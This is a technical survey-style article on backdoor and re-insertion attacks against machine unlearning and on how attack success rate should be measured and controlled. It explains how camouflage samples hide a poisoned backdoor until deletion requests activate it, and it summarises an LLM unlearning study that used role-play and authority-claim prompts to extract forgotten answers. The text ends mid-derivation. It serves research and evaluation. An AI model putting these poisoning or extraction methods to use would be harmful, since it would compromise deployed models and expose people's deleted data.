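# Re-insertion and backdoor attacks on machine unlearning, and how attack success rate measures them

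## Machine unlearning, deletion requests and backdoors

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if its training data had never contained certain records. Deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it, so the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, still reflect the record. A contributor may have a legal right to erasure, a company may find that some of its data are mislabelled, outdated or under copyright, and a security team may want to remove data that an attacker has planted. A deletion request is a contributor's request to remove given records from both the training data and the model. Once a service honours such requests, people outside the company can cause its model to change, and an attacker can design an attack that relies on those changes.

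### Notation and the reference model

The training set is $D$, the forget set (the records to remove) is $D_f$, and the retain set (everything else) is $D_r = D \setminus D_f$. A learning algorithm $A$ takes a data set and returns a model, so $A(D)$ is the original model. An unlearning procedure $U$ takes that model and the forget set and returns an unlearned model, $U(A(D), D_f)$. The standard for judging the unlearned model is the retrained reference model $A(D_r)$, which the same algorithm produces from scratch on the retain set only. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) sets up the problem this way, with slightly different symbols.

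Training is partly random. The starting parameters and the order of the data vary, so two runs on identical data end in different places, and comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model number by number settles little. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare distributions of models. On their definition, unlearning succeeds when training on $D$ and then unlearning $D_f$ yields exactly the distribution of models that training on $D_r$ alone would have yielded. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, use a weaker condition, certified unlearning, which tolerates a bounded gap. For every set $T$ of possible models it requires

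$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{P(U(A(D), D_f) \in T)}{P(A(D_r) \in T)} \le e^{\epsilon},$$

and with $\epsilon = 0$ the two distributions coincide again.

The reference model, which is retrained without the forgotten data, can still classify most of that data correctly. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, removed 100 images of one class from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and retrained. The retrained model misclassified only 19.3% of the removed images, because it had learned the class from the other pictures. A model that misclassifies every forgotten image has gone further than retraining would, and its errors may even reveal which images were forgotten.

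### How the recurring methods work

Researchers usually call an unlearning method exact if it relies on full or partial retraining, and approximate if it adjusts the parameters of the existing model. Experiments on attacks often use the same six methods.

Full retraining discards $A(D)$ and runs $A$ on $D_r$. It meets the definition by construction, but the provider must repeat the whole training run for each request or batch of requests. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) has a baseline called "naive retraining", but its description suggests that the network first trains on $D$ and then continues on $D_r$, in the hope that it forgets $D_f$. Most researchers would call that fine-tuning, and it can fail to make the network forget. When Golatkar and colleagues fine-tuned on the retain set, the network still classified all 100 "forgotten" CIFAR-10 images correctly.

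Bourtoule and colleagues introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which prepares for deletion requests in advance. The provider splits $D$ into $S$ disjoint shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. The provider adds each shard's data to training in $R$ successive slices and saves the model's parameters before each new slice. To delete a record, the provider retrains only that shard's model, starting from the parameters saved just before the record's slice was added. For a single request, the best-case speed-up is $(R+1)S/2$, or 510 with 20 shards of 50 slices. Measured speed-ups for groups of requests were far smaller. On Purchase, a simple benchmark, SISA processed eight requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining and lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, it processed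 39 requests only 1.36 times faster and lost 19.45 points of top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses). Starting from pretrained networks reduced that loss to about 2 points.

SISA seems better described as exact unlearning, because the provider retrains the affected model without the record and the result matches what SISA would have produced on $D_r$. The reference model is then also a SISA ensemble, not a single network. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, instead class SISA as approximate. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), in its analysis of SISA-style algorithms, gives the exact guarantee for requests that do not adapt to the published model, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who watches the model and chooses deletions accordingly.

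A first-order update makes a single correction to the parameters. Warnecke and colleagues derive it for the general case in which corrected records replace faulty ones; with nothing put in their place, it reduces to

$$\theta_u = \theta^* + \tau \sum_{z \in D_f} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z, \theta^*),$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the trained parameters, $\ell$ for the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) and $\tau$ for a small constant, the unlearning rate. Ordinary training moves the parameters so as to lower the loss on a record, and this step moves them the other way. The provider has to calibrate $\tau$ against some measure of forgetting. Warnecke and colleagues prove certified unlearning for strongly convex losses, such as that of regularised logistic regression. For deep neural networks they offer experiments only.

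PUMA (Performance Unchanged Model Augmentation) removes the forget set and reweights the remaining data to make up for the loss. Wu, Hashemi and Srinivasa (2022), in *PUMA*, start from influence functions, which estimate how the parameters would shift if one training record counted for slightly more or less. For each record $i$ they compute such a shift, $\phi_i$, and its effect on a chosen performance measure, $\psi_i$. They then look for small weights $\lambda_j$ on retained records that bring $\sum_j \lambda_j \psi_j$ close to $\sum_{k \in D_f} \psi_k$, and update

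$$\theta_u = \theta^* + \eta \Big[ \sum_{k \in D_f} \phi_k - \sum_{j \in D_r} \lambda_j \phi_j \Big],$$

with $\eta$ well below 1. The left-hand sum takes out the forget set and the right-hand sum repairs the damage to performance. Wu and colleagues state plainly that they want to preserve the original model's performance and are not trying to match a model retrained on $D_r$. An attack that succeeds or fails against PUMA is therefore weak evidence about what retraining would have done.

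Fisher forgetting adds noise to a trained model's parameters. The version that Golatkar and colleagues use for deep networks is $\theta_u = \theta^* + s F^{-1/4} n$, where $n$ is Gaussian noise, $s$ sets its strength and $F$ is the Fisher information on the retain set, which measures how strongly the model's predictions there depend on each parameter. Parameters that matter mainly for the forget set therefore receive much more noise than those that matter for the retained data. Error on the 100 CIFAR-10 images was 23.3%, near the reference of 19.3%, but ordinary test error rose from 14.4% to 19.8%.

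Relabelling assigns random wrong labels to the forget set and briefly continues training the model. *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026) defines the objective as the average loss on the relabelled forget set plus a weight times the average loss on the correctly labelled retain set. To forget a whole class, Graves and colleagues relabel every example in it; to forget particular examples, they replace each one with a few mislabelled copies. The method takes little compute, but it may hide information instead of removing it. In Golatkar and colleagues' tests, networks treated with random labels relearned the forget set very quickly, and their confidence on the forgotten images clustered around chance level, quite unlike a retrained model's.

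### An ordinary backdoor

Poisoning means tampering with training data, either to make a model worse in general or to make it fail in a chosen way. Backdoor attacks do the latter. For example, an attacker might want a classifier that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object to answer "ship" on demand. The attacker pastes a small white square into the corner of some pictures of dogs and trucks, labels them all "ship" and gets them into the training set. The altered pictures are the poisoned samples, the square is the trigger and "ship" is the target class. A model trained on this mixture of ordinary and poisoned pictures learns to associate the square with "ship". It still recognises an ordinary picture of a dog, but classifies the same picture as "ship" when the square is added.

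*How Secure Is Forgetting?* (Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoored model $f$ with two conditions. The model returns $f(x) = y$ for a clean input $x$ with true label $y$, and $f(x + \Delta) = y_t$ once the attacker adds the trigger $\Delta$, where $y_t$ is the target class. Benign accuracy measures how often the first condition holds, and attack success rate measures the second, as the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. An attacker needs both to be high, because a model that performs badly on clean images is unlikely to be deployed.

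The attack just described is dirty-label because its poisoned samples are visibly mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "ship". In a clean-label attack every crafted sample keeps its correct label, so the attacker may plant the trigger only in pictures that really show ships. This is harder because the ship already accounts for the label, so training tends to give the square little weight. Attackers therefore tend to compute the alteration instead of pasting on a fixed mark. For instance, in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) train a network to generate a different faint pattern for each image. They argue that the effort is worthwhile because many attackers have little control over labels and because an inspector can spot mislabelled records more easily.

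### Where an attacker can act

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, sort attackers by role: people who contribute data, people who send deletion requests and people who merely use the finished model. One person can hold all of these roles, and generally becomes more dangerous with each. For the attacks that matter here there are four points of access:

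- contributing data before training, as in a crowdsourced collection;
- sending deletion requests, usually for records that the attacker contributed;
- adding data after a deletion, when the provider updates the model or someone trains a copy of it further;
- querying the model, to learn how it behaves or to present the trigger.

None of these requires a break-in. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who can submit a limited number of samples and later request the removal of a few, but who cannot interfere with training, edit parameters or choose which model is deployed. They also require that the forget set contain only records that the attacker submitted and the provider used, since a real service would presumably check a request against its files. Some published attacks do not meet this requirement.

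In federated learning, many clients train one model while keeping their data local. Each client sends parameter updates to a server, which combines them. Federated unlearning removes the contribution of a client, or of some of its data, from the shared model. Either the server or the clients can carry it out.

Attackers also differ in what they know. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. Liu and colleagues' definition also includes the data and the training and unlearning algorithms. With black-box access, the attacker knows none of this and sees at most the model's outputs. Liu and colleagues call everything in between grey-box. Zhang and colleagues claim a strong form of black-box attack, in which the attacker fixes the trigger in advance and needs no information about the rest of the training set. Other attackers train a surrogate model to stand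 in for the victim's. Zhao and colleagues use surrogates to simulate both the training and the unlearning before submitting anything. The attacker then doesn't need to see the real parameters, but has to assume that the simulation resembles what the provider will do. An attack tuned against one unlearning method might well do worse against another.

### Activation, re-insertion and survival

Three threats combine these elements: activation by deletion, re-insertion and survival. All three concern how particular data or a planted behaviour influences a model after a deletion. They differ from attacks that infer or reconstruct the deleted records, and from attacks that only slow unlearning or lower accuracy.

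To activate a backdoor by deletion, the attacker submits two sets of crafted data, the poisoned samples $D_p$ and the camouflage samples $D_m$ (which some papers call "mitigation samples"). The camouflage samples suppress the backdoor as long as they remain in the training set. In one simple design, they carry the trigger together with their true label, such as dogs with a white square, labelled "dog". If $D_c$ is the clean data, the provider trains on $D_c \cup D_p \cup D_m$ and gets a model that largely ignores the square. The attacker then requests the deletion of $D_m$, perhaps in several small batches to avoid suspicion, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Every record in the request has a correct label and was in the training set. The deletion leaves $A(D_c \cup D_p)$, an ordinary backdoored model.

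The retrained reference model therefore contains the backdoor. A provider who retrains faithfully delivers the model the attacker wanted, even though unlearning has not failed. An approximate method that does not fully match the reference model might even weaken the attack.

Re-insertion makes deleted data influence a model again. The data can return through a copy. For example, if two contributors submitted the same picture and the deletion request covers only one record, the other stays in $D_r$, and the reference model legitimately learns from it. Someone can also train the unlearned model further on the deleted data or on related material, which researchers call relearning. Relearning alone does not show that unlearning failed, because Shafi K. P. and colleagues describe ideal unlearning as leaving a model that would process the returning data as entirely new, and a model can learn new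 data. The speed of relearning is more informative. Golatkar and colleagues count the passes through the forget set that an unlearned network needs before its loss drops to a fixed level, and compare the count with that of a network that never trained on those data. A much lower count for the unlearned network suggests that the information was still in its parameters.

Survival occurs when the model owner tries and fails to remove a backdoor. Here $D_f$ contains the poisoned samples and the reference model $A(D_r)$ is clean, yet the unlearned model still responds to the trigger. This is a failure of unlearning only if the forget set was complete. An owner who has found only half of the poisoned samples may retrain perfectly and still keep the backdoor, which is a failure of detection. Bourtoule and colleagues left the repair of poisoned models out of their study because the owner only needs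 to undo the harm, whereas their definition of unlearning requires removing every trace of the data. Backdoors can also help verify deletion. Li and colleagues describe schemes in which contributors plant a backdoor in their own records, request deletion and then try the trigger, taking a high success rate as a sign that the provider has not removed the data.

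## How attack success rate is defined and read

Researchers measure a backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) on the original model and again on the unlearned one, and are mostly interested in the difference. An ASR means little unless the reader knows which inputs the researchers counted and what the deletion was supposed to remove.

### Formulas

Let $V$ be a set of labelled test images that do not appear in the training data, and let $V_{\neq t}$ be those whose true class is not the target class $y_t$. For a model $f$ and a trigger $\Delta$,

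$$\mathrm{ASR}(f) = \frac{1}{|V_{\neq t}|} \sum_{(x,y) \in V_{\neq t}} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x+\Delta) = y_t\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the attacker computes a different pattern for each image, as Zhao and colleagues do, $\Delta$ becomes a function of $x$ and the rest stays the same. Benign accuracy uses the whole test set, without the trigger:

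$$\mathrm{BA}(f) = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{(x,y) \in V} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x) = y\big].$$

Now write $f_0 = A(D)$ for the original model, whose training data include the attacker's contributions, and $f_u = U(f_0, D_f)$ for the unlearned model. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} = \mathrm{ASR}(f_0), \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}} = \mathrm{ASR}(f_u), \qquad \text{ASR gain} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}.$$

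Benign accuracy is also measured before and after unlearning. The gain in attack success rate is a difference in percentage points, though some authors prefer a ratio. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) reports that unlearning in some cases more than doubled the attack success rate. A rise from 2% to 5% and a rise from 40% to 90% would both fit that description, so readers need the starting value to interpret a ratio.

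ASR after unlearning also depends on how far the deletion has gone. Zhang and colleagues delete their camouflage samples in ten batches, and on CIFAR-10 the rate was 5.24% after the fifth batch and 77.66% after the last. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* shows the rate climbing steadily within a single approximate unlearning run until it levels off. Stopping the procedure early would presumably leave a provider with a weaker backdoor and lead a researcher to report a weaker attack.

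### Inputs already in the target class

The formula leaves out triggered pictures that already belong to the target class. If the target class is "ship", a good classifier should label a picture of a ship with a white square in its corner as "ship", whether or not the classifier has a backdoor, so that label is no evidence of an attack. Zhao and colleagues count only triggered inputs from other classes, and Zhang and colleagues add the trigger only to test images whose label differs from the target. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023), which deals with removing backdoors, also restricts its analysis to samples outside the target class.

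A hypothetical example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 images, 1,000 of them in the target class, and the researchers add the trigger to the other 9,000. The model assigns 900 of these 9,000 to the target class before the deletion and 7,920 afterwards. Suppose also that, both before and after the deletion, the model correctly classifies all 1,000 target-class images when they carry the trigger.

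| Counting rule | ASR before | ASR after | ASR gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 9,000 images from other classes | 10% | 88% | 78 points |
| All 10,000, with target-class images as successes | 19% | 89.2% | 70.2 points |
| All 10,000, with target-class images as failures | 9% | 79.2% | 70.2 points |

In the middle row, the 1,000 ships add the same number of successes before and after the deletion. This nearly doubles the low rate before it but barely raises the high rate after it, so the backdoor looks less dormant than it was and the deletion seems to have less effect. In general, if a share $q$ of the test images belongs to the target class and the model classifies all of those correctly, the rate becomes $(1-q)\,\mathrm{ASR} + q$ and the gain is multiplied by $1-q$. The error is small with dozens of equally common classes but severe with two, because a perfect model without any backdoor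 would then score 50%.

The bottom row is there because published definitions can be ambiguous. *ReVeil* (2025), which presents another deletion-activated attack, describes the rate as the proportion of triggered samples that the model misclassifies as the target label. A ship classified as "ship" is not misclassified, so it cannot count as a success, but a reader could include it in the denominator. A perfect attack on this test set would then score 90%.

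### What a high rate means after a deletion

Huang, Mao and Zhong (2024) present a deletion-activated backdoor in *UBA-Inf*. They take a low ASR before unlearning to show that the camouflage works and the attack is stealthy, and a high ASR afterwards to show that the deletion has activated the backdoor. In one experiment, they produce the unlearned model by training from scratch without the camouflage samples, so the high ASR there reflects the attack's success and is not evidence that the deletion failed.

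Other researchers want a low ASR after unlearning. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (Balordi, Stella and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that resets the parameters most informative about the data to be forgotten. The paper tests the method against a planted backdoor and counts neutralising the trigger as a success. When the forget set consists of the poisoned samples, the backdoor serves as a marker for them, so a high ASR after unlearning suggests incomplete removal. The statistical checks that let contributors verify deletion with a planted backdoor use the same reasoning.

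An 88% in a results table could therefore come from a flawless deletion or from a failed one. Knowing what was in the forget set usually resolves this, but not always, since the owner may have missed some of the poisoned samples or the attacker may have kept a few back. The more reliable comparison is with the retrained reference model. Its rate, $\mathrm{ASR}(A(D_r))$, shows how much of a backdoor the retained data produce by themselves, and the difference

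$$\mathrm{ASR}(f_u) - \mathrm{ASR}(A(D_r))$$

shows how far the unlearning method has departed from retraining in this one respect. If the reference model in the constructed example also scores 88%, the difference is zero and the backdoor comes from the retained data. If it scores 2%, the retained data cannot account for the other 86 points.

| | Reference model has a low ASR | Reference model has a high ASR |
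|---|---|---|
| **Unlearned model has a high ASR** | The method left the backdoor in place, or created one | The retained data carry the backdoor, and the method reproduced what retraining gives |
| **Unlearned model has a low ASR** | The trigger no longer works, as after retraining | The method did not reproduce retraining, and the attack failed against it |

Equal attack success rates (ASR) do not prove that an unlearned model and a retrained model behave alike. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) object that many papers compare them only by accuracy, although two models with nearly the same accuracy may treat individual forgotten samples differently. The objection seems to apply to ASR too, since two models can both score 88% but fail on different pictures.

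### Controls

The retrained reference model is one of five controls needed to interpret a reported ASR. Without that model, a reader cannot tell whether the data or the unlearning method caused the backdoor. The other four are a model that was never poisoned, deletion of the same number of ordinary samples, benign accuracy after the deletion, and repeated runs with different random seeds.

A trigger can mislead a classifier that has never seen poisoned data. A large sticker may cover the object, and a computed pattern may work as an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that causes a wrong answer even if the training set is untouched. Without a never-poisoned model for comparison, the researcher attributes the trigger's own effect to the poisoned samples. To limit this effect, Zhao and colleagues penalise patterns that fool a clean model when they optimise their trigger. Their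 never-poisoned CIFAR-10 classifier still assigned 3.93% of triggered images to the target class.

Chance level is not a valid substitute for this control. Random guessing among ten classes would put 10% of images in the target class, but a classifier with 93% accuracy misclassifies only 7% of ordinary images. If those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, fewer than 1% of ordinary images from other classes end up in the target class. An ASR of 10% may therefore mean that the backdoor is already partly active before deletion, or that it has partly survived an attempted removal.

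An approximate unlearning method changes the model's parameters whichever records it has to forget, and that change alone may strengthen a backdoor. To measure this effect, the researcher starts again from the same poisoned model and unlearns an equal number of ordinary samples with the same settings. Without this comparison, the researcher could wrongly attribute the whole rise in ASR to deleting the camouflage. Zhao and colleagues ran a close variant, unlearning the unaltered originals of the camouflage images. ASR rose from 12.67% to 36.78%, compared with 87.87% when they unlearned the camouflage images. Most of the effect seems to depend on the camouflage, but about a third of the rise appeared without its removal. This control should matter less with full retraining, because leaving out a few hundred ordinary images from tens of thousands would rarely change a model much.

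Benign accuracy after deletion helps distinguish a backdoored model from a broken one. If unlearning damages a ten-class model so badly that it labels every image "ship", and "ship" is the target class, its ASR is 100% even though the trigger has no effect. Its benign accuracy on a balanced test set, however, is only 10%. Damage can also look like successful backdoor removal, because a model that guesses at random assigns only about a tenth of triggered images to the target class. Less extreme cases are harder to judge. In the experiment just mentioned, benign accuracy fell from 93.35% to 83.24% as the backdoor became active, and a provider might well refuse to deploy a model that had lost ten points. Counting how many images from other classes the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is absent is a useful further check that takes almost no extra work.

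Random seeds matter because a large test set says nothing about variation between training runs. For a rate of 88% on 9,000 images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{9000}} \approx 0.0034,$$

so sampling of the test images accounts for an uncertainty of about 0.7 points either way at the usual 95% level. That is the precision for one trained model. Another run on the same data might give a quite different rate. If three runs gave 95%, 88% and 54% (again invented numbers), the mean of 79% would describe none of them well, and an attacker gets only the one model that the provider happens to train. Zhang and colleagues average five runs and Zhao and colleagues three. Averages over so few runs are better than a single result, but they can easily miss an occasional failure, so it helps when authors also print the individual values or their spread.

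### Other events reported as attack success

Some attackers use no general trigger and want the model to misclassify one particular picture. Each trained model then gives only one success or failure, so researchers repeat the training and define the attack success rate as the share of runs in which the picture gets the wrong label. Each trial is a whole training run, and there are rarely many of them. Seven successes in ten runs give a rate of 70%, but an exact 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 93%.

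Zhang and colleagues also have an attack of this type, but they measure its success rate on one image and 50 variants of it, made by adding slight random noise. The variants were not in the training data. The rate was 0% before deletion and 100% after it, averaged over five runs, but within each run all the test inputs were nearly the same picture. The result therefore shows reliable control over only one small region of possible inputs. Their trigger-based attack has to work on thousands of unrelated images, so its rate after deletion is not comparable with this one.

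In privacy research, "attack success" usually means a correct guess about the deleted data. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning*, study a server that compares the models before and after a client's deletion in order to infer the labels of the deleted records. If the records are medical, the label might be a diagnosis. For a true set of labels $L$ and a guessed set $\hat{L}$, they define

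$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{|L \cap \hat{L}|}{|L \cup \hat{L}|}$$

and average it over 100 attacks. This gives credit for partly correct guesses. If the deleted records were cats and dogs and the server guesses cats, dogs and ships, the score is two thirds. An attacker who made that sort of mistake every time would have an ASR of 67% without ever naming the right set.

The baseline for such a score is random guessing. If the deleted data carried three of ten labels, an attacker who knew the number and picked three at random would score about 20% on average. Wang and colleagues report 62.3% to 93% when a client deletes 1% of its data, far above that baseline. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds that black-box attacks do somewhat worse than white-box ones but stay well above random guessing. These attacks don't involve planting anything in the models. The attacker infers the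 labels from the change between one model and the next, so a high rate is compatible with a perfect deletion.

An attacker uses membership inference to try to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Naderloui and colleagues describe the usual test as a game. A researcher trains a model, unlearns some records, and flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an unlearned record or one that the model never trained on. The attacker queries the unlearned model and guesses which it is. Random guessing is right half the time, so a 55% success rate is barely better than chance, whereas a backdoor that worked on 55% of triggered images would be serious.

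Naderloui and colleagues also argue that average success hides the few records that are badly exposed, particularly if the researcher picks the records at random. They prefer the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, which is the share of forgotten records that the attacker identifies while wrongly flagging only 1% of the never-used ones. Chance level is then 1%. Against a method based on gradient ascent (training steps that raise the loss on the forget set), their attack reached at least 20% on two image collections. In a separate test, they measure how well an evaluator can tell the unlearned model's output on a record from a retrained model's. Success in that test does indicate imperfect unlearning, so it is the most similar to the comparison with the reference model above.

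Free text raises a different difficulty, because there is no fixed label to check an answer against. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, leave the decision to another language model. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and used four unlearning methods to make it forget two of them. A second model then wrote prompts to draw out the answers to the 40 questions about those two authors, in eight styles that included role play, claims of authority and multiple choice. A judge model gave each response a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed. With $n$ responses,

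$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[s_i > 0.2].$$

The averages for the four methods ran from 72.8% to 84.3%. Gupta and colleagues' "unprotected base model", apparently the model before unlearning, scored 87.5%. The prompting model rewrote failed prompts and tried again, so the rates depend partly on how many attempts it had. When the researchers asked the same questions plainly in seven other languages, 2.95% of the responses counted as leaks. They used a different rule for this test, based on word overlap with the reference answer, and warn that the two figures are not directly equivalent.

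To check the judge, one of the researchers labelled ten responses without seeing its scores and agreed with it on seven. Two of the three disagreements were false alarms. In one, an author's father is a florist and his mother a game developer in the reference answer. The unlearned model made them an architect and a journalist, but the judge scored the response at 0.739. In the third disagreement, the response revealed the correct fact but scored 0.190, just under the threshold. Gupta and colleagues chose the ten examples deliberately, to cover all the methods and prompt styles, and say that the audit does not estimate the judge's accuracy. They also report a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and a measure of word overlap. This offers limited reassurance, because the false answer about the parents closely follows the wording of the true one, and a measure of word overlap would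 probably also score it too high.

Some of the answers are also easy to guess. In the paper's main illustration, a prompt recovers Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Another response that counts as a leak states that he is male. A model that had never trained on his biography might well have given the same answers. Gupta and colleagues use a model trained only on the retained authors as the standard for another metric, but they compare their attack success rates with the unprotected model. Without testing such a retrained model on the same prompts with the same judge, it is hard to say how much of the 72.8% is recovered information and how much is guesswork or error by the judge.

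## Formal analysis: why a correct deletion can help an attacker

When a deletion request covers only camouflage samples, the retrained reference model is still trained on the poison. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes such an attack. Its attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen picture, but the same argument applies to a backdoor that must work on any picture with the trigger.

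### Exact unlearning

As before, the provider trains on clean data, poisoned samples and camouflage, $D = D_c \cup D_p \cup D_m$, and the deletion request covers $D_m$. Exact unlearning then has to give

$$U(A(D), D_m) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus D_m) = A(D_c \cup D_p).$$

The two sides have the same distribution, so the expected attack success rate after deletion equals that of an ordinary backdoor attack without camouflage. A provider who unlearns exactly can avoid completing the attack only by refusing the request or finding the poisoned samples.

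The derivation does not depend on how the camouflage works. Camouflage affects only $A(D)$, the model before the deletion, so the attacker has two separate problems. The poisoned samples must work by themselves, or deleting the camouflage achieves nothing. The camouflage must also hide them. If it is too weak, the attacker has a conventional backdoor that a provider could discover before deployment.

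If both work, a provider who scans the model before release and finds nothing has not tested the model that will be in use after the deletion. The attacker also chooses when the attack takes effect. In a hypothetical example from Di and colleagues, a social media platform's image filter starts to let through a compromising picture of a politician shortly before an election.

### Certified unlearning

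The argument extends to approximate methods with a certificate of closeness to retraining. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relax the condition with the factor $e^{\epsilon}$ by adding a small extra allowance, $\delta$. For every set $T$ of models,

$$P(U(A(D), D_f) \in T) \le e^{\epsilon} P(A(D_r) \in T) + \delta,$$
$$P(A(D_r) \in T) \le e^{\epsilon} P(U(A(D), D_f) \in T) + \delta.$$

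Guo and colleagues first state the condition for removing one record. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) gives a version for whole subsets and for the model's output on a given input. The attack argument requires the guarantee to hold for the whole forget set, since an attacker may delete hundreds of camouflage samples.

Let $T$ contain the models that assign a particular triggered picture to the target class. Write $P_{\text{ret}}$ for the probability that the retrained model is in $T$ and $P_{\text{unl}}$ for the probability that the unlearned model is. Rearranging the second inequality gives

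$$P_{\text{unl}} \ge e^{-\epsilon}(P_{\text{ret}} - \delta).$$

If the attack succeeds against the retrained model with probability 0.95, and the provider guarantees $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, then it succeeds against the unlearned model with probability at least $0.905 \times 0.94 \approx 0.85$.

Applying the first inequality to the models outside $T$, on which the attack fails, gives a higher lower bound. The probability of failure is at most $1.105 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \approx 0.065$, so the attack succeeds with probability at least 0.93. Both lower bounds are valid, and this one is tighter when $P_{\text{ret}}$ is close to 1. Each holds for every triggered picture separately, so averaging over the test pictures gives the same bounds for the expected attack success rate.

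A provider could weaken the unlearning guarantee by choosing a larger $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 3$, the lower bound on the attack's success rate drops to about 5%, so the attack might fail. But the certificate would also allow the model to retain a great deal about the people who asked for deletion. A method therefore activates the backdoor more reliably the closer it comes to fully deleting the requested data.

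The same certificate protects a model owner who deletes the poisoned samples instead. If the trigger works 2% of the time on a clean retrained model, the first inequality limits its success rate after unlearning to about 3.2%.

Di and colleagues give no such bounds, but they also expect their attack to work against any approximate method proven to produce a model close to a retrained one. The only approximate method they tested was amnesiac unlearning, by Graves and colleagues. In an attack of this kind, the attacker can fix the forget set before training instead of watching the model and choosing deletions in response, so a guarantee that covers only requests made without regard to the published model still applies.

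### Why camouflage suppresses the backdoor

A toy model shows how the suppression might work. Suppose a model can see only the trigger, and must state a probability $q$ that the right label is the target class. Its training set has $p$ poisoned samples labelled with the target class and $c$ camouflage samples, all labelled with one other class. Training with the usual logarithmic loss minimises

$$-p \log q - c \log(1-q),$$

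and setting the derivative to zero gives $q = p/(p+c)$. With 100 poisoned and 300 camouflage samples, the model gives the target class a probability of 25% and predicts the other class. After the deletion of 250 camouflage samples the probability is $100/150$, or 67%, and the prediction flips.

| Camouflage samples left | Probability of target class | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25% | Other |
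| 200 | 33% | Other |
| 100 | 50% | Tie |
| 50 | 67% | Target |
| 0 | 100% | Target |

An attack success rate counts only predicted classes, so in the toy model it would stay at 0% through the first 199 deletions of camouflage samples and be 100% from the 201st on. Pictures in a real test set would change class after different numbers of deletions, so the rate would rise more gradually. A similar threshold effect may explain why Zhang and colleagues saw almost no backdoor activation after half of their deletion batches and a strong backdoor after the last.

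The counts should not be taken literally. If the 300 camouflage samples carried nine different labels, each label would have only about 33 samples, and the target class would already lead with 25%. The attacker would then need more than 900 camouflage samples. In a real network, the dog behind the white square also favours the label "dog", so the attacker may need far fewer. Huang and colleagues report effective camouflage with one camouflage sample for every four backdoor samples, a ratio that would give the target class 80% in the toy model. Samples evidently differ in how much they influence a network, so attackers try to craft especially influential ones.

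In one special case the cancellation is exact. Di and colleagues take a classifier with labels $y = \pm 1$ and the linear loss $\ell = -y f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the model's score for the input. For each poisoned sample $(x, y)$ the attacker adds the same input with the opposite label, $(x, -y)$. The two losses add up to

$$-y f(x) + y f(x) = 0$$

whatever the parameters are. The total loss, and every gradient of it, is then the same as on the clean data alone, and training proceeds as if the attacker had contributed nothing. Deleting the added copies brings the poison back at full strength. With the logarithmic loss of the toy model, such a pair would not vanish but would pull the prediction towards 50%.

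Di and colleagues note that this construction is restrictive. It covers only two classes and a linear loss, half of the pairs carry wrong labels, and a provider can defeat it by removing every picture that appears with both labels. In their tests with a similar but not fully linear loss, the construction hid 40% to 71.5% of the successful poisonings, depending on the setting.

### Influence functions and opposing gradients

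For other losses the attacker can use influence functions, on which PUMA also relies, to predict what the removal of a sample will do. For one record $z$ out of $n$, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, derive

$$\theta_{-z} - \theta^* \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta^*).$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the trained parameters and $\theta_{-z}$ is the parameters after removal. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction, so its inverse allows larger parameter changes in directions where the loss on the other records rises slowly.

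Now let $a = (x + \Delta, y_t)$ be a triggered picture with the target label. The loss on $a$ is low when the attack works. Adding up the estimated effects of deleting every camouflage sample gives

$$\text{change in } \ell(a) \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{z \in D_m} \nabla_\theta \ell(a, \theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta^*).$$

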